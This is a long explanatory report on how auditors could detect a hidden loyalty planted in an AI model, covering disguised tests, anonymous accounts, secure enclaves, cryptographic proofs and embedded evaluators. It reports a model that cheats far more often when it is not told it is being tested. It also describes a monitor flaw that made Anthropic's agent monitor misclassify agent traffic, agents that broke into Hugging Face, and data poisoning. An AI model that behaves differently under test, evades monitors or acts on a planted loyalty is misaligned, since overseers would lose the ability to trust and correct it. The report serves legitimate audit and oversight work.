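A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls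 it very tentative. It also measured cheating rather than hidden loyalty, and announcing a test is a much stronger hint than most auditors would give.

Still, an auditor could be more likely to miss cheating if the audit is obvious. A model that cheats 7% of the time has an 11% chance of never cheating in 30 independent runs. At 34%, the chance is about one in 260,000.

The obvious remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. To test the minister's assistant, the auditor could start with real requests that civil servants sent last month, keeping their typos, long attachments and half-finished instructions, and change only the minister's name and related details. The requests should arrive during office hours, among unrelated ones about parking permits and meeting notes. A scenario that another AI model invented from scratch may be too tidy or too dramatic, and an extraordinary temptation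 in the first message is a clue that the request is a test.

The auditor can also check whether the disguise matters by running the same requests with and without a sentence saying this is a test. If the assistant treats the minister like everyone else when told about the test but softens the summaries when not told, its behavior depends on whether it detects a test. If the results are the same, the auditor learns less, because the assistant may have recognized both versions as tests.

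Reading old conversations avoids the problem, because nobody was testing the assistant when it wrote them. The auditor could check a random sample of last month's briefings for favoritism. But real briefings about different ministers also differ in many other ways, so they are harder to interpret than a controlled comparison.

### How anonymous can an auditor be?

A company can link accounts through payment cards, phone numbers, network addresses and patterns of use. A florist's account that asks for 1,450 summaries of inspections of five government ministers will stand out. Spreading the work over 29 accounts reduces that to 50 each, but the accounts may still look related if they use similar wording. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their network addresses and imitate normal users. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for the company to identify the auditor.

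New accounts may also get different service than old ones do. Some assistants remember earlier conversations or adapt to the user, and a company may test updates on only some customers. The auditor should spend months using some accounts for ordinary tasks before the audit begins.

Official routes for researchers don't solve the problem. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) notes that companies often make auditors disclose the purpose of an evaluation before granting access to a programming interface, which may compromise the results. The alternative is a sock-puppet audit, in which software imitates a user. But a company's terms of service may forbid automated queries or false identities, and an auditor who breaks them could lose the accounts and, depending on the country, face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

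A company that wants a credible audit can reduce this risk by agreeing to unannounced sampling. It would promise not to sue the auditor or close the auditor's accounts, and would let the auditor keep the account names and dates secret until the sampling was over. The company would know that someone was testing its service sometime that year, but not which customer.

Auditors can't use anonymous accounts to test a system if the public can't open accounts on it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing about AI in the US government, point out that the executive branch classifies its own evaluations of leading models, but that many officials and most congressional offices use the same commercial products as everyone else. Outside researchers can test those products without permission, and so check much of what the government relies on.

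This doesn't work for a version built for one agency, a model on a classified network, or a model that a developer uses only internally. In these cases, the auditor needs someone with legitimate access to send the test requests from a normal account, and someone with authority to approve it. For the minister's assistant, a few dozen civil servants in different offices could each submit some of the auditor's requests during their ordinary work, but the minister's own office might have to approve this.

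## Can auditors get deep access without exposing secrets?

A few dozen civil servants could pass an auditor's requests to the minister's assistant, but they can't hand over the assistant's weights or training data. The developer controls those and fears losing them, along with its methods. The auditor needs secrecy too, because a developer that knows which minister the auditor suspects can prepare for the questions. Volkswagen had to write software that recognized an emissions test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an AI developer, by contrast, usually knows about every test and keeps control of the model throughout.

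They call this a mutual privacy problem and state it in terms of sets. The model owner *M* and the evaluator *E* each have a private set *P*, which they want to keep from the other. Each also has a required set *R*, which they need from the other. The problem is mutual when

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

The owner wants to hide things the auditor needs, such as the training data, and the auditor wants to hide its test questions from the owner. The owner needs assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, but rarely needs to see the questions themselves. The easiest way to get that assurance, though, is to watch everything the auditor does, including the tests.

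Some people think owners should watch audits because they know their models best and can help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment that it could have helped the evaluator ARC (now METR) find more concerning behavior if it had known more about ARC's approach. They reply that owners can instead give auditors more access and information, even if auditors then have to rediscover some things. That reply is especially convincing when the company's leaders are suspects, but losing the owner's help is a real drawback if an outside attacker planted the loyalty.

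Five arrangements try to protect secrets during an audit, and each leaves both sides trusting somebody or something.

| Arrangement | What the developer has to trust | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | That visitors take nothing out | That the computers show the real material and nobody records the searches |
| Owner-approved queries | Its own reviewers | That the developer allows the right questions and runs them honestly |
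| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the agreed software | The same, and that the developer loaded the right weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | The same, and that the proof concerns the right weights |
| AI intermediary in secure hardware | The chip maker, and that the answers give away no secrets | The chip maker, the AI's competence, and that the records are complete |

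### Rooms on the developer's premises

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers protect confidential records. Researchers with special sworn status enter a secure building without their electronics and work on its computers. They then submit their code to an analyst and leave without their results. If the project passes a review, the analyst runs the code and sends them the output.

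An AI developer could offer a similar room, which would suit a loyalty search because the auditor could follow up a clue at once. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. No international body exists to organize it, and governments may fear espionage by foreign evaluators. These obstacles matter less when the auditor and the company are in the same country. Some companies already host embedded evaluators.

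The main weakness is that the suspect owns the room and its computers, which can record every search and may not hold all the files. The auditor could hide the searches by bringing their own computer, copying the data onto it inside the room, and destroying that computer's storage before leaving. They would still need a way to check that the data was complete.

### Queries that the owner approves

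OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, replaces the visit with a server. Its system, PySyft, works as follows.

1. The owner loads the real data onto the server, along with a mock version that has the same format but invented contents.
2. The auditor downloads the mock version and uses it to write audit code.
3. The auditor submits the code to the owner.
4. The owner reviews the code and approves or rejects it.
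5. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads only the result.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. Researchers found that its recommendation algorithm didn't disproportionately favor highly suggestive videos. They never saw the underlying data, which spared both sides an extensive legal review.

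This worked because Dailymotion was willing to answer the question. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to then, owners had the right to approve or deny each research question. In a loyalty audit, that rule would let the developer under suspicion veto the auditor's questions. A guilty developer could approve 49 of 50 queries, reject the one about the minister, and truthfully say it had allowed 98% of them.

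The auditor could submit the same query for five ministers, so that a single refusal would stand out. But the query reveals whom the auditor suspects, and the developer could remove the incriminating documents and then approve it. The auditor can detect this only if someone outside the company already holds fingerprints of the original data.

Reviews also take time, and auditors searching for a hidden loyalty can't list their questions in advance. One researcher in Anthropic's auditing game found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes. If such a search took 20 queries, each prompted by the last result, and the owner spent two working days reviewing each query, the reviews alone would take eight weeks.

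A better rule would have the developer approve limits on search results instead of individual questions. For example, the developer could accept any search that returns only counts and at most 100 documents. OpenMined allows automatic approval, which could apply such a rule within seconds. Beers and Toner want legislation for cases where owners refuse important research. They cite a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. A similar body could set the limits for loyalty audits. But as long as the search runs on the developer's server, the developer can see the search terms.

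### Secret tests on secret weights

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the computer's owner can't read, and it signs a statement of which software is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave in *Double Blind Evals* to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that Google could not see. Their procedure has five main steps.

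1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides check the signed statement before sending anything.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided that a tool confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
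5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August 2026. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

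In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so the trial protected nothing of value. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* presents it as a test of feasibility. Anthropic could also read the evaluation code, which would have been a serious leak in a loyalty audit.

The pilot used prepared sets of prompts, but an auditor of the minister's assistant would want to write new ones after reading the replies. This should be possible if the approved code accepts any prompt, because the developer reviews only the code. The auditor could then send all 1,450 requests about five ministers without revealing an interest in any of them. A new kind of analysis would need another approval, so the auditor should submit a broad set of tools at the start.

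Those tools could include white-box methods. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used a tool inside an enclave to read the activations of GLM-5.1, an openly downloadable model with about 744 billion weights. The test used eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in the result.

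| Test | What ran | Reported cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | GPT-2 on five rows of data | The evaluation took under two hours after setup |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 in ordinary use | 6.7% more time |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 with the tool attached | 33.4% more time |
| Google DeepMind pilot, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% more computation, a figure cited from Nvidia and not measured in the pilot |

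The enclave's overhead rises when the tool is attached because the tool makes the main processor send many more separate instructions to the graphics chips, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. But the tool slows the model a lot even without an enclave. In one set of runs, attaching it made the model 3.5 times slower, and the enclave then added 38%.

Enclave technology has improved quickly. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, listed lack of support for multiple graphics chips as a limitation. Tlaie was working with Pour Demain on the GLM-5.1 evaluations a year later. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing costs.

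### Chip makers and whoever loads the weights

The signature on an enclave's statement depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip. If those numbers leak, or the manufacturer misuses its certification keys, somebody could fake the whole audit. Nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect the chip's lowest layers of software. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter them to target one audit. That helps against a dishonest AI company, but less against a government that can pressure the manufacturer.

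Enclaves can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* cites attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and others that interfere with the computation directly. Its design lets users stop trusting a version of the software once someone finds a flaw in it.

In the Gemini pilot, Google built the model, owned the data center, and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's statement. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role requires more trust in Google. They also could not replace all of Gemini's proprietary code with open components, so nobody could check every part of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup.

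That seems reasonable for a safety benchmark, where the main worry is that the questions might leak into later training. It would not be enough if Google's own leaders were suspected of planting a loyalty. The auditor should then use another company's data center, independent verification, and software that outsiders can inspect in full.

Even a perfect enclave proves only which weights it ran, so the developer could load a clean version of the minister's assistant for the audit. The auditor still has to compare the fingerprint of the loaded weights with attestations from the production service and with the checkpoint fingerprints held outside the company.

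### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint. The auditor then supplies a test. The developer runs it and returns the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

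However, the developer sees the test. Bucknall and colleagues raise this objection to two 2024 proposals, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could also hide the test, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

Speed is the main obstacle to running language models with cryptographic privacy. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a reported overhead of hundreds of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token summary would take more than eight hours. The 1,450 summaries needed to compare five ministers would take about 500 days if the auditor ran them one after another.

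Proofs are also poorly suited to exploration, because each new question needs a new proof. They would be more useful for confirming a specific finding, for example that a model softens 30% of its summaries for one minister and 20% for another.

### An AI model that reads the records

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral person or organization could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. Such intermediaries are hard to find because, as OpenMined points out, people who understand an industry well enough to judge its data usually work in it, which gives them a conflict of interest.

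Duddu and He have a language model inside an enclave answer questions about the records. The model reads every record in a fixed order, writes a short note on anything relevant to the question, and then answers from its notes. Because it reads every record, the operator can't work out which ones mattered. Another model checks the answer for sensitive information and, if it finds any, has the answer rewritten. The enclave signs statements covering the records, the model and the answer.

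This arrangement is promising for a loyalty search because the auditor can ask questions in ordinary language, keep them secret and follow up on the answers. But Duddu and He let the data's owner decide what is sensitive. A guilty developer could put the minister's name on the list of sensitive terms, and the system would then remove it from every answer. The two sides should agree beforehand that the names of public officials are exempt. Since the exemption would cover hundreds of people, it wouldn't reveal which official the auditor is asking about.

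### Searching for the minister's name

In the earlier example of a billion training documents, the minister's name appears in 40,000, including all 250 poisoned ones. Duddu and He tested their system on only 1,000 passages, so this search adds a keyword stage to reduce the number of documents to read.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the search program and the reading model. They also agree on what may leave the enclave: two counts for each name, and up to 100 flagged documents per search with private citizens' details removed.
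2. An enclave starts in a third company's data center, and both sides check its signed statement.
3. The developer sends the encrypted documents. The enclave calculates their fingerprints and compares them with the ones an outside party received before training. A missing or altered file causes a mismatch.
4. The auditor sends an encrypted list of five ministers, with their initials, job titles and common misspellings. The auditor also adds 100 invented examples of favoritism to measure how many the reading model misses.
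5. The program scans all billion documents and keeps the roughly 200,000 that mention one of the five. The reading model rates each one for favoritism. It also reads enough filler to bring the total to 250,000, so that the running time doesn't reveal the number of matches.
6. The enclave reports how many documents mention each minister and how many of those the model flagged, leaving out the invented examples.

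If the reading model is as accurate as the filter in the earlier example, it again flags nearly 290 documents for the suspect and about 40 for each of the other four ministers. The ten counts fit into 25 bytes, too few to hold any useful part of the training data.

The auditor then asks for 100 random documents from the suspect's flagged set, and about 86 of them are poisoned. If 70 of those came from the same source, the auditor could search for everything else from that source, including documents that never name the minister. This search wasn't planned when the audit began, but it needs no new approval because it stays within the agreed limits.

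An 8-billion-weight model would take just under three chip-hours to read 250,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, given the compute per token and chip speed assumed earlier. An enclave overhead of 7%, the upper end of what Duddu and He cite, adds about 12 minutes. If the poisoned documents never name the minister, the model may have to read all one billion documents, which takes about 11,000 chip-hours, or $33,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Because each pass would cost that much, the auditor should collect many questions and have the model answer them in a single pass.

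The result also depends on the reading model. If the developer knew which model the auditor would use, it could test the documents against that model beforehand. The two sides should therefore choose the model only after the outside party has the data's fingerprints. The 100 invented examples provide a partial check on how well the model works.

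## What access do outside evaluators have today?

To search a billion training documents for a minister's name, an auditor needs the developer to grant access to them. Few outsiders have had this kind of access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints of a model through a programming interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. That began to change in 2026. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed, on very different terms, to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access that can come close to an employee's.

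### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance, described earlier, AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several checkpoints through an interface, with output probabilities and the model's written reasoning; an organization chart; written statements about training | Nearly everything the company says | Already possible in January 2026 |
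| 2, moderate | Key systems with gray-box access; samples of training logs; part of the training data; compute records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All models with white-box access; the training data; compute accounts and logs with cryptographic proof of origin; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
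| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to well-funded experts | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

A level 1 auditor of the minister's assistant would question it through the interface and receive a written statement about how the company trained it. If the chief executive had ordered the loyalty, the auditor could not trust that statement. A level 2 auditor would read some of the training data and use statistical tests to check whether the audited model is the one civil servants use, but the company might have chosen which data to show.

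Level 3 removes most of that discretion, because the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. But according to Brundage and colleagues, a typical level 3 conclusion is that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed threshold. Fine-tuning on 60,000 conversations would probably fall below that threshold. They also say that a very skeptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high. Only level 4 is meant to catch small hidden runs and selective disclosure, and so to rule out material deception.

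Brundage and colleagues thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet, because of what each requires. Level 3 depends on compute accounting, which they call technically challenging, and on cryptographic records of training. Fang and colleagues produced false training histories for small image classifiers, which shows that such records were far from reliable. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, mathematically verified software and destructive tests on sample chips. It probably also needs a government to provide legitimacy and access to national security information.

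Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. The 35-million-chip-hour pretraining run in the earlier example would cost about $105 million at $3 per chip-hour.

Some of the technology has improved since January, as Google DeepMind's enclave pilot in August showed.

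### The case for embedding

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes the problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By the time outsiders test a model, it may have been at work inside the company for months, where it could, for example, poison its successor. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing a checkpoint can't show, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

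Charnock and colleagues, whose paper comes mainly from the research organization GovAI, add that a company can protect its secrets better in its own offices than over the internet. Evaluators can also follow up on unexpected findings more quickly, find weaknesses before an incident and investigate faster after one.

Two early assessments provide some evidence for this. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic and so become much less likely to monitor them. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with only a checkpoint and a list of prompts could hardly have found it.

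The second assessment shows that evaluators can work on site and still have limited access. In July and August, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data sets and request more complete transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

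Charnock and colleagues warn that one risk to developers is staff telling an evaluator in the corridor about concerns they never raised with management. For an auditor looking for a secret loyalty, the chance to hear such concerns may be the best reason to work on site.

Companies have reasons to hesitate besides protecting trade secrets. A court might order evaluators to hand over what they found. While embedding is voluntary, a company that volunteers also risks embarrassment that a less cooperative competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues suggest reassuring developers with exit clauses, which could even let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That would be a serious mistake in a loyalty audit, because a guilty developer would leave. The evaluator would at least need the right to announce the withdrawal.

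Charnock and colleagues organize the choices into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Their recommendation for now |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment (whether models behave as intended) | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
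| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms that both sides agree on beforehand |
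| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an independent oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

They also want developers to give the evaluator their reasons when they refuse a request, and evaluators to tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Both rules would help with the minister's assistant, where one refused file or one deleted paragraph could contain all the evidence.

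### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The company likens the six METR staff to resident bank examiners. It also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

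In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI listed four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle is that the developer should have time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for an ordinary flaw, but a developer responsible for a hidden loyalty could use that time to delete records. The evaluator would therefore want to store a copy or fingerprint of the evidence outside the company first.

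OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length OpenAI's descriptions of every assessment except Transluce's.

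| Agreement | Systems, data and staff open to the evaluators | Size and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like access to internal information | Six people, ongoing | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data; evaluation results; monitoring records; researchers who can provide context | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
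| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One assessment of that run, and a second on monitoring that is only preliminarily agreed | OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their unedited reasoning; selected alignment evaluations; transcripts from training; safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
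| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs | A continuing collaboration | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes what it learns |

If all six Apollo evaluators work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks in METR's March pilot at Anthropic. The extra labor matters when the evidence is spread over thousands of transcripts.

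Apollo's team can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that somebody added 3,000 conversations about the minister to a training file. The evaluator can publish that only if OpenAI confirms it or the evaluator finds the conversations, which depends on whether the file is among the "relevant" training data that OpenAI provides.

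If Transluce found that an internal model favored the minister, it couldn't tell the public. It would tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that receives the unredacted report. Transluce can also take complaints about access directly to that committee, bypassing OpenAI's executives. This route is valuable if the executives are suspects, provided the committee acts.

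On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Transluce's pilot is as long as a level 1 audit and includes some level 2 material. Apollo's is closer to level 2. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic is long enough for level 3, but level 3 also requires cryptographic records of training and the authority to examine any decision, and employee-like access alone provides neither.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

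Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the program and calls the assessors credible, but he concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its pledges under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise when it presented the agreements, and he takes the omission as a sign that it is retreating from that promise.

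NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives more detailed objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could stop the engineer in the example from speaking at all, because a manager would learn about the contact before the evaluator heard the engineer's account.

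OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

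These replies make the program look more useful than its critics suggest, but they don't show that evaluators have access like an employee's. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. It has agreed with OpenAI on a broader assessment for early 2027, although the details aren't settled.

Apollo has since complained too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Apollo is allowed to describe such limits publicly, which at least prevents OpenAI from presenting a narrow review as a broad one.

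NPR also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, who said afterward that they worried the company was walking back its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". NPR doesn't give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, so they are weak evidence of how the company treats staff who help auditors. The dismissals could still make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

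The evaluators' independence is also open to question, most clearly in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, its work is better described as outside help than as an audit.

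Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace. Individual evaluators need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures will let readers judge the conditions, but they won't remove any conflicts of interest.

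### Would these agreements reveal a secret loyalty?

Apollo Research's four questions about subversion are whether training rewards it, whether tests bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A loyalty that the chief executive ordered falls outside that definition because the company's leadership intended it.

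Apollo narrows the subject further, to models that try to subvert the mechanisms for aligning and controlling themselves or their successors. That would include an assistant that tried to pass its loyalty on to the next model, but not one that only softened bad news about a minister. Apollo's evaluators may also come across a loyalty while reading training data for other reasons. This is more likely if a lone insider planted the loyalty and OpenAI's leaders aren't selecting the data to hide it.

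METR's assessment at OpenAI is broader. It looks for misaligned behavior that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and METR sets its own priorities, so it could choose to swap politicians' names in test conversations. But the assessment covers only one reinforcement-learning run. If somebody added a hidden loyalty later, while adapting the model for a government customer, that run wouldn't contain the evidence.

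Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than search for a particular fault. If none of the company's alignment evaluations compares how a model treats different politicians, Transluce can still point out the gap. Its announcement mentions deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading), but not planted loyalties. The only training material it lists is transcripts, which wouldn't include the data sets a loyalty might have come from. It mentions executives only as people who may settle disputes, and doesn't mention interviewing them or reading their messages.

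Goodfire might notice an odd internal feature during training, and OpenAI's researchers could investigate it. This protects an honest company against an insider or an outside attacker, but offers little protection against leaders who control what happens to the finding.

METR's access at Anthropic is the most promising of the five. Anthropic says it can't publish some material, such as training information, and instead offers evaluators deep access to its information, so METR may well be able to search training data. Anthropic describes METR's task as risk assessment, which is broad enough to include looking for a planted loyalty if METR chooses to. METR has also shown that it will publish uncomfortable findings. In November it released a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, which raised concern among researchers.

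Even employee-like access has a limit when the developer's leadership is under suspicion. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see what senior alignment researchers or employees doing similar risk assessments see. If a chief executive and two engineers planted the loyalty, they would have hidden it from those employees, so an evaluator with the same access may be deceived too.

The evaluator does have two advantages over the employee. It looks for discrepancies full-time, and METR can publish what it finds. But to examine the chief executive, an evaluator would need something closer to the level 3 right to investigate any decision, including access to the private messages and approvals of people whom ordinary employees may not question.

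Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. These evaluations could cover hidden loyalties without a new kind of audit. For example, a developer would state that no model it runs is disposed to favor any person or organization beyond what its published specification describes. The evaluators would then ask for whatever they needed to test that claim. A developer that refused to make the claim would have to explain why.

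### What the law and the White House Accord require

All the agreements above are voluntary, and a company can decline to renew them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compelling access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

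These powers belong to the Commission, so METR or Apollo could use them only if the Commission appointed their staff. The powers may also not cover unreleased models. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, reports that some lawyers think an exemption for research covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, a company might be able to keep a secretly loyal model outside the Commission's powers by using it only internally.

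Charnock and colleagues describe three other sets of rules.

| Rule | What it requires | What it could contribute to a loyalty search |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models | Outside testing, at companies that chose to sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit compliance with the law's requirements | A yearly visit, focused on whether the company follows the rules |
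| California SB 53 | Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models | A document written by the company, with no access for an auditor |

The two state laws concern catastrophic risk. An AI that helps its principal seize power would surely qualify as such a risk, but an assistant that keeps one minister's name out of reports on overspending might not. An Illinois auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant without checking for the second kind of loyalty.

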